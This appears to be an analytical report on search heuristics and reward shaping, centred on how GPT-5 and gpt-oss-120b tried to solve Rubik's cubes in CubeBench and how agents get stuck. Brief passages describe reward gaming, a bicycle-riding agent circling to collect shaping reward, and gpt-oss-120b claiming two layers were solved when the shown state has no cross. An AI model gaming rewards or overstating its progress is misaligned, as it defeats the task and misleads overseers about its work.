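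The small discs make the estimate misleading because they can always move out of the way. Wilt and Ruml describe a state close to the goal where the large discs need about one more move but the small ones are badly placed, so the total estimate is 10. In another state, the large discs have hardly begun to move but the small ones are on the target peg, so the total is 9. Greedy search explores the second state first, along with everything it can reach from there at an estimate of 9 or less, even though the small discs will have to leave the target peg before the large ones can move there.

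The sticker score has the same weakness. It gives equal credit for every correct sticker, whether or not that sticker can stay in place during the solution. In the trap above, 42 stickers are correct, but that number has to fall by ten before the cube can be solved.

Wilt and Ruml propose goal distance rank correlation as a way to predict whether a heuristic suits greedy search. It measures how well the heuristic puts states in order of their true number of moves from the goal. One version uses Kendall's tau, which compares states in pairs:

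τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and −1 means every pair is reversed. In this simple form, ties count as neither right nor wrong.

For example, on the route out of the sticker trap, the cubes at distances 4, 3, 2 and 1 score 42, 38, 32 and 42. Of the six pairs, two are in the right order, three are in the wrong order and one is tied, so τ = (2 − 3)/6, or about −0.17. On this route, the score is slightly worse than chance at identifying which cube is nearer.

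That route was chosen because it goes badly. A fairer test compares every cube at depth 1 with every cube at depth 2, which makes 12 × 114 = 1,368 pairs:

| Score | Nearer cube scores higher | Tied | Nearer cube scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stickers | 1,296 | 72 | 0 |
| Solved faces | 1,152 | 216 | 0 |
| Layer stage | 226 | 1,132 | 10 |

The sticker score gets 95 per cent of these pairs right and the face score 84 per cent. The layer score gets 17 per cent right and gives the two cubes the same value in most of the rest. These figures fit GPT-5's results in the text view, where it solved the fewest cubes with the layer score. But they don't explain why GPT-5 did slightly better with the face score than with the sticker score, a difference that could easily be chance.

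Average error is a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. Wilt and Ruml measured it in ten test problems and found that it had little connection to how well greedy search worked. In the ordinary sliding-tile puzzle, the heuristic was off by 33 per cent on average, and greedy search was the fastest method they tried. When they changed the puzzle so that moving some tiles counted more toward the solution's total than moving others, the average error fell to 29 per cent, but greedy search became slower than more cautious methods.

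The order of states was more informative. TopSpin is a puzzle in which a turnstile reverses a few neighbouring discs on a ring. With a three-disc turnstile, the rank correlation was 0.42 and greedy search did well. With a four-disc turnstile, the correlation was 0.27 and greedy search examined more states than A*.

*Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) reports a similar result for heuristics learned from examples. Kendall's tau predicted a heuristic's quality in greedy search better than the size of its errors did.

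The best ordering of states also depends on the search method. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* found that a heuristic trained to rank states for greedy search could perform poorly in A*, because A* also counts the moves already made. Even a score that ranks nearly all of the cube's states correctly could have a local optimum where a particular search begins.

### Why the stages of a method are a poor measure of distance

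The layer score measures progress along one particular route to a solved cube. It seems sensible because people solve cubes in those stages, and someone who has finished two layers is further through the method than someone who has finished one. However, the shortest solution usually takes a different route.

The layer method also takes many turns. Gao and colleagues reproduce a program in which gpt-oss-120b tried to carry it out. The program used a standard sequence of eight quarter turns to put one edge piece into the middle layer. If all four middle edges need the sequence, this stage takes 32 quarter turns, plus any needed to bring the pieces into position. Any cube can be solved completely in 26 quarter turns or fewer.

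During those eight turns, the score mostly falls or stays level. If the bottom layer is finished at the start, the cube is at stage 2. With the front face as one side of the slot and the right face as the other, the score changes like this:

| Turn | Layer stage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Top | 2 |
| Right | 0 |
| Top reversed | 0 |
| Right reversed | 1 |
| Top reversed | 1 |
| Front reversed | 0 |
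| Top | 0 |
| Front | 2, or 3 if this was the last middle edge |

A searcher that judges each turn separately would reject the second turn. Even one that judges the whole sequence would see no gain for the first three edges, because the score rises only when all four are in place. The same is true of the bottom layer's corners, although a person following the method would regard each of the first three as progress.

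The layer score would work better if the program already knew the method and treated each standard sequence as a single move. It would then never score the positions in the middle of a sequence, where solved pieces are temporarily out of place. The program would still need a way to count individual pieces within a stage, but the stages would come in the right order. GPT-5's reward, however, was calculated after every quarter turn, so it included those temporary losses.

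Scoring progress by stages can guide search well when later stages don't undo earlier ones. Wilt and Ruml found this in a sliding puzzle with three rows and four columns. One of their heuristics tracked only the tiles along two outer edges of the board. Once those tiles are in place, the rest of the puzzle can be solved without moving them, and only 360 arrangements remain. Greedy search with this heuristic examined only 258 states on average.

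A second heuristic tracked tiles in a checkerboard pattern. Once those tiles were in place, the rest were usually in the wrong order, and fixing them meant moving the finished ones again. Greedy search examined 11,583 states with this heuristic. A* did about equally well with both heuristics, examining between 1.2 and 1.5 million states. Tracking the outer edges guided the search better because it did not have to break them up later.

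A cube's layers resemble the outer edges of the sliding puzzle, but a quarter turn moves eight pieces at once. The layer method can protect finished pieces only by moving them away and bringing them back, so the number of finished stages gives a turn-by-turn searcher little guidance on what to do next.

### Misleading scores in other puzzles

The same problems appear in puzzles designed for human players. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from games written in PuzzleScript, a language for making small grid puzzles. Its software automatically derives a heuristic from each game's winning condition. For example, if the player has to reach a door, the heuristic is based on their distance from it.

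They trained agents by reinforcement learning, with the same kind of reward as in CubeBench: the change in the heuristic after each step.

In *Atlas Shrank*, the player has to carry boulders back and forth to build stairs up to the exit, but the heuristic ignores the boulders. The trained agent walked along a corridor until it was directly below the exit, several floors down, and stayed there. Every useful next step took it further from the exit, and random exploration almost never produced the long sequence of steps it needed.

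In *Sokoban*, where the player pushes crates onto targets, the heuristic adds up the distance from each target to its nearest crate. The agent greedily reduced that total and missed the solutions, some of which require moving a crate away from its target first. Some mistakes in *Sokoban* also can't be undone, unlike those on the cube, because a crate pushed into a corner can never come out. In *Blocks*, where the player moves several characters at once, the agent quickly improved its score but left one character in a dead-end corridor beside the last target.

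The agents did better when the solution was short or the score changed often. They learned to solve *Slidings* and *Kettle*, which need only a few moves. In *Notsnake*, where the player has to colour a grid, the score changes with nearly every step. The agent never solved the game, but it got closer than breadth-first search did in a million steps.

Earle and colleagues conclude that heuristics in these games are often sparse or even misleading. Their experiments support this as a description of how the agents got stuck, but are weaker evidence that the heuristics did harm, because every trained agent received one. An agent rewarded only for winning might have done even worse, especially on long puzzles. Training also differs from a single search because a bad reward can teach the agent a lasting habit.

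Breadth-first search, which ignores the heuristic, completely solved half of the selected games within one million states. A* used the same kind of heuristic as the trained agents and quickly solved a relatively large number of games. It keeps other positions in memory, so when standing below the door doesn't help the player, A* can go back and continue from one of those positions.

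## Does reward-shaping theory guarantee that a progress reward does no harm?

A 1999 theorem guarantees that a reward like CubeBench's does not change which behaviour is best. An agent may still fail to find that behaviour, and a score that measures progress poorly can make finding it take far longer.

### What the theorem guarantees

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task's own reward to give a learner some guidance before it first reaches the goal. The learner trains on the sum, but its designers still judge it on the original task. The behaviour that collects the most extra reward may not be the one that does the task best.

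Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this danger. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so a reward that arrives k moves from now counts for γ^k times its face value. The extra reward is

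F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies with this extra reward are exactly the optimal policies without it.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over three moves, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T moves only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. Every policy then gets the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀), which can't change the ranking of policies.

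When a run can end, the term left over after the cancellation must be the same whatever the agent did, and designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero at every ending (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). When γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the theorem).

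Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. A designer who uses such a reward therefore has to know something about the environment to be sure that it is safe.

### Rewards that pay an agent to go in circles

The best-known failure came a year before the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so riding in a circle earned a reward on every lap. As Klassen quotes them, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

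Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. By repeating this forever, it can collect more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the 3 instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a step back also loses that 3. Going forward and back then loses 2 in total, the same as without the added reward.

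A potential-based reward stops an agent from gaining reward by going in a cycle, but it does not penalize the cycle. If the task has no penalty for moves either, the agent can wander without losing reward. *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022) discusses this problem in a program that shortens mathematical expressions. Under one reward scheme, long sequences of moves carried no penalty, so the program could apply an identity repeatedly and return to an expression it had already seen. The paper proposes adding a penalty for repeating an action without shortening the expression.

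### How the theorem applies to the cube

CubeBench's reward, φ(s′) − φ(s), has the potential-based form with γ = 1. An agent therefore earns a total of zero for any sequence of moves that returns the cube to its starting state, such as turning one face four times, however the score changes in between.

Turning the front face of a solved cube, then the top face, and then the front face back leaves a position with a layer score of 1. Along the three-turn solution, the score goes to 0, 0 and finally 7, so the rewards are −1, 0 and +7, which add up to +6. A 31-turn solution from the same position would also earn +6, and ending in any unsolved state would earn less, because only a solved cube scores 7. Solving the cube is therefore still the best outcome for an agent that maximises its total reward.

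A greedy searcher rejects the first correct turn because it earns −1. Ten of the twelve possible turns earn −1. The other two, both turns of the top face, earn 0 but leave the cube one turn further from solved.

The theorem does not cover this searcher, which compares only the next rewards instead of maximising total reward. This amounts to setting γ to 0, so the formula for a safe reward becomes F = −Φ(s), which is the same for all twelve turns. The only potential-based reward that is safe for a purely greedy searcher therefore gives it no guidance. CubeBench's reward is safe for an agent that, unlike this one, weights distant rewards as much as immediate ones.

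Even a small mismatch in γ breaks the exact cancellation, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for rewards that are plain differences. With γ = 0.99, putting 12 stickers in place and then displacing them gives a discounted reward of 12 − 0.99 × 12 = 0.12, so the agent can gain a little reward by repeating the pair of turns.

The time limit causes another problem, because a CubeBench run can end before the cube is solved and the agent keeps the rewards it has already received. Suppose that every cube starts at stage 0. One strategy solves half of the cubes and leaves the rest at stage 0, while another brings every cube to stage 5 but solves none. If solving a cube also adds the benchmark's separate reward of 1, the first strategy averages 4 points per cube and the second averages 5.

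Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must be zero even where a time limit cuts off a run. Under that rule, the progress rewards in this example would cancel for both strategies, so the first would score 0.5 and the second 0. An agent that could solve every cube would not be affected with or without the rule. The ranking goes wrong only among agents that sometimes fail, which include every language model that Gao and colleagues tested.

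This theory concerns agents that maximise reward. GPT-5 only read the scores and, in some runs, chose to write programs that searched for higher ones, a choice the theorem does not cover. The theorem shows that the reward leaves a solved cube as the best result, but GPT-5 was already trying to solve the cube. It needed the score to help it choose the next few turns.

### What shaping does to learning speed

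For one common kind of learner, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as changing its starting Q-values. A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that keep a table of Q-values. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other instead starts with each Q-value higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as in most standard methods.

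Wiewiora points out that when the starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. When they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time is polynomial. The 1999 theorem does not rule out an exponential delay, because the optimal policy stays the same.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko tested a learner on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential. Every optimal move then earned zero, and every other move earned less. When all Q-values started at −1 or 1, the learner did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. If the values start too low, the first move tried looks better than the untried ones, so the learner keeps repeating it. If they start too high, the learner has to try every move, possibly several times. Starting at zero worked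 much better, and starting 0.01 away from zero worked best.

Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states, which has much the same effect as choosing better starting values. The constant doesn't change the order of the states, and in theory it shouldn't change the best policy, but it made learning faster in their experiments. The method is less useful when runs are short or when some endings are much better than others, because the constant can make every ending look attractive or every ending look bad.

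They also note that the discount factor, which the shaping reward needs to preserve the optimal policy, can give small improvements a negative reward. If the sticker score were the potential and γ were 0.9, a turn that raised the count from 38 to 42 would receive 0.9 × 42 − 38 = −0.2.

Other results are positive, but they require a good score. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied a learner with a rough estimate, Ṽ, of each state's value, and assumed that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm uses the estimate to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its own value estimates, so it can rule out some states without exploring them thoroughly. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a maze can skip the half that leads away from the goal. The reward the agent loses while learning then depends mainly on the states it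 can't rule out this way.

The layer score would be useless here because it is 0 for most cubes one turn from solved, and no multiple of 0 is as large as their true value. Adding 1 to every score would remove the zeros, but β would then have to be so large that the estimate could not rule out any solvable cube.

We can also judge a shaping reward by how soon it gives useful feedback. Bahrpeyma describes work by Laud and DeJong, who defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They showed that when the horizon is short, learning time can depend on a small critical region instead of the whole problem. In the cube example, the first positive reward comes on the turn that solves the cube, so the layer score doesn't make positive reward arrive any sooner, and it adds a penalty before that turn.

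A good score may also need to be paired with an exploration bonus. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a small problem whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. With only a bonus for exploring new states, the learning effort is n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2). Adding a learned shaping reward cuts this to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both numbers are 10, the effort falls from 220 to 22 or less. The agent still needs the exploration bonus to reach its first success, because the shaping reward in this example spreads useful information only after that.

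Gupta and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based rewards and more often hand-craft rewards that could bias the result. This choice makes sense if practitioners worry less about bias than about the agent never reaching the goal.

### Can a learner discover that a score is bad?

Some methods adjust the influence of a shaping reward according to how well the agent does on the real task. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) describes a method that trains the agent on the task reward plus a weighted shaping reward, and also learns which weights improve the agent's performance on the task reward alone. In tests on balancing a pole and controlling simulated bodies, the method exploited helpful shaping rewards, and it ignored unhelpful ones or sometimes made them useful. For example, if a shaping reward reliably favored the wrong actions, a negative weight would make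 it favor better ones.

More recent work has tried to make the two-level approach practical. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes reward shaping among the uses of its general algorithm. It also notes that several policies may be equally good under the shaped reward but differ on the real task. The upper level then needs a rule for choosing between them before it can evaluate the shaping.

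Claims that a shaping method is safe need checking. Bahrpeyma reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a potential that changes over time, and claimed that this preserved the optimal policies. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change those policies, and that the necessary correction removed much of its benefit. Their alternative uses the advice to influence the agent's choice of action directly, without changing the reward, and gradually reduces that influence to zero. Under certain conditions, the agent then learns an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading.

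None of the methods Bahrpeyma reviewed both chose its shaping reward by measured performance and guaranteed that the optimal policies would stay exactly the same. Bahrpeyma presents this as a gap in the reviewed work, not a proof that the two are incompatible.

These methods would be hard to use on a single cube. The two-level approach compares performance on the real task across many attempts, but an agent working on one cube gets zero real reward until it succeeds, whether the score is excellent or useless. Fading the score out over time would still be possible, since that doesn't require evidence about the score's quality.

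### Rewards for solving equations and finding formulas

Algebra has the same difficulty as the cube, because a useful step often makes an expression longer. For example, the natural way to show that (x + 1)² − x² − 2x − 1 equals zero is to expand the square first, which adds terms before they all cancel. A program rewarded for shortening the expression is penalised for that first step. Shuhailo, Chvalovsky and Pevný (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Learning Struggles with Expression Simplification*, argue on theoretical grounds that a poorly designed reward may be one reason reinforcement learning often does worse than specialised programs at this task.

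*Curiosity-driven RL for symbolic equation solving* (O'Keeffe, 2025) used such a reward to train programs to solve equations for x. The reward for each step was the drop in the equation's complexity, measured as the number of nodes and edges in the tree that represents it. Each program trained on one equation for three million steps, in ten separate trials. Programs trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved ax + b = 0 in every trial but c(ax + b) + d = 0 in only 10 per cent of trials.

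The reward may explain part of this difference. The solution of the first equation, −b/a, is simpler than what the program started with. The second equation's left side has 17 nodes and edges, and its solution, (−bc − d)/(ac), has at least as many. So solving it earns no net reward, and O'Keeffe describes no separate bonus for a correct solution. One recorded solution begins by expanding the bracket, which doesn't reduce the complexity either.

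PPO did much better with a bonus for unfamiliar states. With the best of four such bonuses, it solved the second equation in every trial, c + d/(ax + b) = 0 in 80 per cent of trials (up from 20 per cent), and the two hardest equations in 40 and 50 per cent (up from zero). A*, using complexity as its heuristic, solved only the three easiest equations.

Bahrpeyma notes that bonuses of this kind are not potential-based and can change the optimal policy. So in O'Keeffe's experiments, a reward that isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy made the harder equations solvable. O'Keeffe did not test a program rewarded only for the solution, so the experiments don't show whether rewarding simplicity helped or hurt.

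In *Symbolic Equation Solving via Reinforcement Learning*, Dabelow and Ueda (2024) rewarded their solver only for a finished solution, not for intermediate steps, and subtracted small penalties from that reward for leftover terms and extra assumptions. They wanted the reward to be free of human ideas about which operations look useful.

*Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data points. Most methods reward a formula for small error. But formulas with quite different structures can fit equally well between −1 and 1 and diverge outside that range, so rewarding low error may lead the search toward the wrong structure. The paper's reward is 1 if a formula is accurate enough at every data point and 0 otherwise.

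Such a reward is rare at first, so their program also learns from failures. It treats an output from a failed attempt as if it had been the target and learns how to reach it. On six formulas of 13 or 14 symbols, the program recovered the exact formula every time, while the best competing method averaged 61 per cent. On ten formulas of 15 or 16 symbols, it recovered 88 per cent and the best competitor 30. No method recovered any formula longer than 30 symbols. Sun and colleagues report that removing the all-or-nothing reward made their program worse, but its advantage over other methods also reflects its different way of learning and exploring.

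Extra rewards can also make little difference when the main reward already works. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with a reward based mainly on whether a program could verify the model's final answer. Partial credit for correct intermediate steps improved the result by 0.4 points, and all the extra rewards together by 1.0.

An all-or-nothing reward has a drawback too, because a failure may reveal almost nothing. *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2024) proves this for a large puzzle made of many small, independent ones. The program first has to make one yes-or-no choice for each small puzzle, and a single wrong choice makes the whole attempt fail without showing which choice was wrong. With n variables divided equally among √n small puzzles, a program that learns only from success or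 failure needs at least 2^(√n − 1) attempts on average. For 400 variables and 20 small puzzles, that is more than 500,000 attempts. Treating failures as if they had been targets, as Sun and colleagues' program does, doesn't help with this puzzle.

A progress score could make the same puzzle easy. If the score counted how many of the 20 small puzzles were still solvable, the program could change one choice at a time and keep each change that raised the count. It would need about 20 tries, because correcting one small puzzle never spoils another.

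## How did the agent come to drop the score, and what did it do instead?

GPT-5 dropped the layer score after several programs built around it had failed on a cube only three turns from solved. It then built a white cross on the bottom face instead. But the white cross is also the first stage of the layer score, and by then GPT-5's random turns had made the cube much harder to solve than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present the run as a capable agent recovering from a misleading reward.

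### What GPT-5 tried

GPT-5 had the full cube as text. The starting position is what you get by turning the front, bottom and front faces of a solved cube clockwise, so reversing those three turns solves it. These are the methods in the printed trace, with the reasons GPT-5 gave for leaving each one:

| Step | Method | Why GPT-5 moved on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hill climbing with two turns of lookahead and random "shakes" | No reliable progress in the score |
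| 3 | Depth-limited search that rejected any turn with a negative reward | Too many branches, so it hit the operation limit |
| 4 | Short random sequences, keeping the best one that raised the score | Too heavy, and no gain in the score |
| 5 | Standard sequences that human solvers use, kept if they raised the score | No progress, and more operation limits |
| 8 | A search for the white cross | It worked |

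Gao and colleagues don't print steps 6 and 7, but they describe everything up to step 7 as an attempt to raise the score.

The program in step 2 tried all 12 single turns and, if none raised the score, all 144 pairs. If no pair helped, it made a few random turns and started again. After 600 rounds it had kept 1,210 turns, and the score was the same as at the start. It made about 200,000 turns in total, including the trial turns and the turns that undid them.

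The climb stalled partly because the score was flat. Along the three-turn solution, the layer score stays at 0 until the last turn, when it jumps to 7. But the program also stopped searching from a good position after only two turns. If it had tried every sequence of three turns, as GPT-5's program did in the corner-view run, it would have found the solution in its first round.

Two of the later methods were unlikely to work. In step 3, GPT-5 tried to cut down the search by rejecting turns that lowered the score. At stage 0 the score can't go any lower, so this rule rejected nothing until the search happened to complete a cross. The standard sequences in step 5 included two that solvers use after finishing the cross, a four-turn sequence and a longer one called Sune. In their usual orientation, both leave the bottom edges unchanged, so neither can complete a broken cross.

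GPT-5 therefore blamed its search method in steps 3, 4 and 5, and changed it each time, before it questioned the score.

### How a three-turn cube became a hard one

At the start, 30 of the 54 stickers matched the face they were on. At the beginning of step 8, only 14 did, which is the average for a thoroughly scrambled cube. Such a cube is almost certainly far from solved. By Rokicki and Davidson's counts, only about one cube in 66 million is within twelve quarter turns of being solved.

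Random turns are a reasonable way out of a local optimum if the searcher can go back when they lead somewhere worse. This program couldn't detect when that had happened, because the layer score was 0 at the start and 0 for nearly every scrambled cube that followed. A position three turns from solved scored no better than a random one. The sticker count would have shown that the position had become worse, and GPT-5 could have calculated that count from the text.

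The program kept a list of the turns it had made, and undoing them at the end of step 2 would have restored the original cube. GPT-5 gave no sign of knowing how close that cube had been to solved, so it had no particular reason to try.

The run is hard to interpret as evidence about the score because GPT-5 was no longer working on a depth-3 cube by step 8. It had to apply its new strategy to a much harder problem than the one it had started on with the old strategy.

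### What GPT-5 dropped and what it kept

In step 8, GPT-5 wrote that the "heuristic-based approaches failed to make progress" and that it would target subgoals directly. Its new program placed the edge pieces of the white cross one at a time, searching for a sequence of up to six turns for each. It could then search for a sequence of up to seven turns that completed the whole cross, in case placing one edge had displaced another. One of the four edges was already in place when the program started.

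The environment still returned a reward after every turn, but the program ignored it. Instead, it ran a blind search for a nearer goal, the cross, and read the cube's text to check whether the right stickers were in the right positions. The printed state confirms that the cross was complete, although no face was solved.

GPT-5 had stopped using the score to choose turns, but it was still following the layer method, which the score measures. The bottom cross is stage 1 of that method, and placing the four white corners, which GPT-5 planned for step 9, is stage 2. GPT-5 also still used the score to confirm its progress, writing in step 9 that the cross had increased the score to 1. The step 8 program didn't print any rewards, so GPT-5 probably worked this out from what it knew about the score, which it had described in step 3 as running from 0 to 7.

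The score and the new program both came from the same beginner's method, which weakens the idea of a clash between an outside reward and the agent's own reasoning. GPT-5 changed how it used the method. The score gave no credit for one, two or three finished edges, while the new program could work toward each edge separately. The program also searched up to six or seven turns ahead, compared with only two for the hill climber.

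The hill climber may have built the cross itself. At iteration 60 its total gain was 1, which under the published definition means the bottom cross was finished. By iteration 80 it had lost that gain. After reaching stage 1, the program searched for a further improvement within two turns, found none, and shook the cube again, which probably broke the cross. In step 8, the program instead stopped when it had the cross and returned control to GPT-5, which could then plan the next stage.

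Gao and colleagues write that GPT-5 "only succeeds" after abandoning the reward, but they only show it solving the cross. The trace ends with the plan for the corners, and they don't say whether GPT-5 ever solved the cube.

### The same change of strategy without a score

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, made a very similar switch, although it had no score to drop. It had the full text of a cube that Gao and colleagues list as depth 8. After some searches that it judged too deep or inefficient, it tried an iterative-deepening search of up to five moves, counting half turns as single moves, but the Python interpreter stopped the program. Two more attempts failed. In step 7, it wrote that its brute-force searches had hit the interpreter's limits and that it would build a white cross step by step.

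gpt-oss-120b's attempt went worse than GPT-5's. The state printed after step 7 has no white cross, because two of the four bottom edge positions don't show white. Yet by step 10 gpt-oss-120b wrote that the first two layers were solved. In step 13 it noticed mistakes in its earlier map of the stickers and rewrote the whole method in one long program. The program failed too, and Gao and colleagues judge that the cube ended no closer to solved.

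GPT-5 also changed methods for much the same reason in the depth-12 run described earlier, where it had no score. It still used search, but began searching from both ends because its previous searches had exceeded the operation limits.

So repeated failure may be enough to explain why GPT-5 turned to the beginner's method, even without a bad reward. The layer score may still have affected how long GPT-5 took to switch, or led it to bring up the white cross sooner, since it had information about the score's stages. One run isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Gao and colleagues also say that switches from search to a human method, like gpt-oss-120b's, are rare, so these two cases reveal little about how often agents make them.

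A controlled test would start many runs from the same cubes. Some runs would have no score, some the layer score, and some a score known to be wrong, such as a fixed random number from 0 to 7 for each unsolved state. If agents dropped the wrong score sooner than the layer score, that would suggest they can judge a score's quality. A fourth group, with the exact distance to the solution as its score, would show whether agents also drop good scores when a search runs out of time.

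The test would also need to reset the cube at the moment of the switch. Otherwise its result would combine the effect of the new strategy with the effect of all the turns made before it. Twenty cubes per group would be too few. Each group would need about 58 independent runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 0.75 to 0.50 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

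### What prompts an agent to switch?

The cube runs suggest that an agent changes its approach when its score has stopped rising, it has hit a limit, and it already knows an alternative. GPT-5 met all three conditions. Gpt-oss-120b had no score, so the other two were apparently enough for it to change.

A hard limit is the clearest signal, because the program stops and the agent has to do something else. A stalled score is easier to explain away, because the agent can decide that it needs a better search, as GPT-5 did in steps 3 to 5. That is sometimes correct, and here a slightly deeper search using the same score would have solved the original cube.

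An agent that notices a failure still needs a better idea. For the cube, both models could describe the widely published beginner's method from memory. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) tests agents on building tasks whose solutions are less familiar. The agent uses a simulated robot arm to put blocks in target positions. Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts at each task and wrote notes to itself between them.

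In one task, two cubes had to end up in mid-air, and the solution was to pick up both together and hold them there. After its first attempt, Claude guessed that an invisible base would support the cubes, although they had already come to rest on the ground. Its notes included a fallback that would put only one cube in its target. In the second attempt it realised that there was no base, but Ghugare and colleagues report that it stuck with a strategy it had noted would not succeed. In the third it changed strategy and used one cube as a base for the other, which can't solve the task. Ghugare and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show an agent recognising a problem without finding a way around it.

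Agents can sometimes find the alternative themselves. In *LoopBench* (2025), language-model agents in a network try to choose colours that differ from their neighbours'. They often start greedily, switching colour whenever there is a conflict, but if neighbours all switch at once, the conflict comes back. After seeing this happen, some agents added a rule to wait a turn before switching, which let the others settle. The repeated switching was easy to see in their records, and the fix was a small change to a rule they already had.

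Many agents don't get that far. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy without systematically testing others, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback (some runs did both). Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often the same model noticed a problem and recovered.

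In a simpler case from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a file-search tool stopped working partway through a task and began returning empty results. Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling it and kept finding new explanations, such as that the file's name might have a number at the end. *STT-Arena* (2026) reports that models also keep to the old plan when conditions change during a task. Even when they notice that something has gone wrong, they often misjudge the cause. GPT-5's first three changes of method partly fit that description, because it mistook a problem with both the score and the lookahead for a problem with the search alone.

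How often agents get stuck varies a lot between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) measured how often consecutive reasoning steps were more than 75 per cent similar in wording. This happened in 55.3 per cent of samples from one model and 3.6 per cent from another. The same two models made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9 and 12.4 per cent of samples respectively. The second model repeated tool calls more often than reasoning, so new wording in an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably show that its actions have changed.

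*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) takes real runs in which an agent has made the same failing move three times, and checks whether the agent then tries something else and whether it acknowledges the repetition. The best response does both, and GPT-5's step 8 would count as one. Some agents change their action without mentioning the repetition, and others just carry on. An agent can also notice the repetition without changing its action, as when GPT-5-mini noted in the Boat Race grid that it was oscillating and kept doing so.

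Designers can instead build the change of strategy into the system. The phone-operating agent in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) has instructions to review its history and change strategy after repeated failures. A separate program checks for loops, such as the same action on the same screen or an action that changes nothing. This check would probably have missed GPT-5's failure in step 2, because every shake produced a new position and only the score showed that the program was making no progress.

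Randomness can also help an agent escape from a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent working on a mechanical puzzle often repeated the same series of joint movements. It eventually broke out of these loops, but the wasted moves often used up its budget before it could solve the puzzle. The paper examines whether errors in what the agent observes are linked to fewer loops, perhaps because the errors make its responses more varied. GPT-5's shakes had a similar purpose, but they changed the cube itself, so the starting position was lost.

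### How people notice that they are stuck

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In *Modelling insight*, Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues describe a 2001 theory in which people work toward a goal and check their progress against a criterion. If a move falls short, they start looking for a different kind of move.

One example is the nine-dot puzzle, in which a person must draw four connected straight lines through all nine dots of a three-by-three grid. The criterion for each line is that it cover at least as many new dots as the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. At the start this is 9/4, or 2.25, so a first line through three dots meets it. The next line then has to cover 6/3, or 2. Someone drawing around the edge of the square covers two new dots with the second line and two more with the third, so both lines meet the criterion. The fourth line also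 needs to cover two dots but can reach only one, so the strategy appears to work until the last move. Fewer than 5 per cent of people solve the puzzle.

More people solved the puzzle when the experimenter drew a first line that stayed inside the square than when the line extended beyond it, even though the solution requires lines that extend beyond the square. Ormerod and colleagues explain that people given the inside line fall short of the progress they need sooner, so they change their approach earlier.

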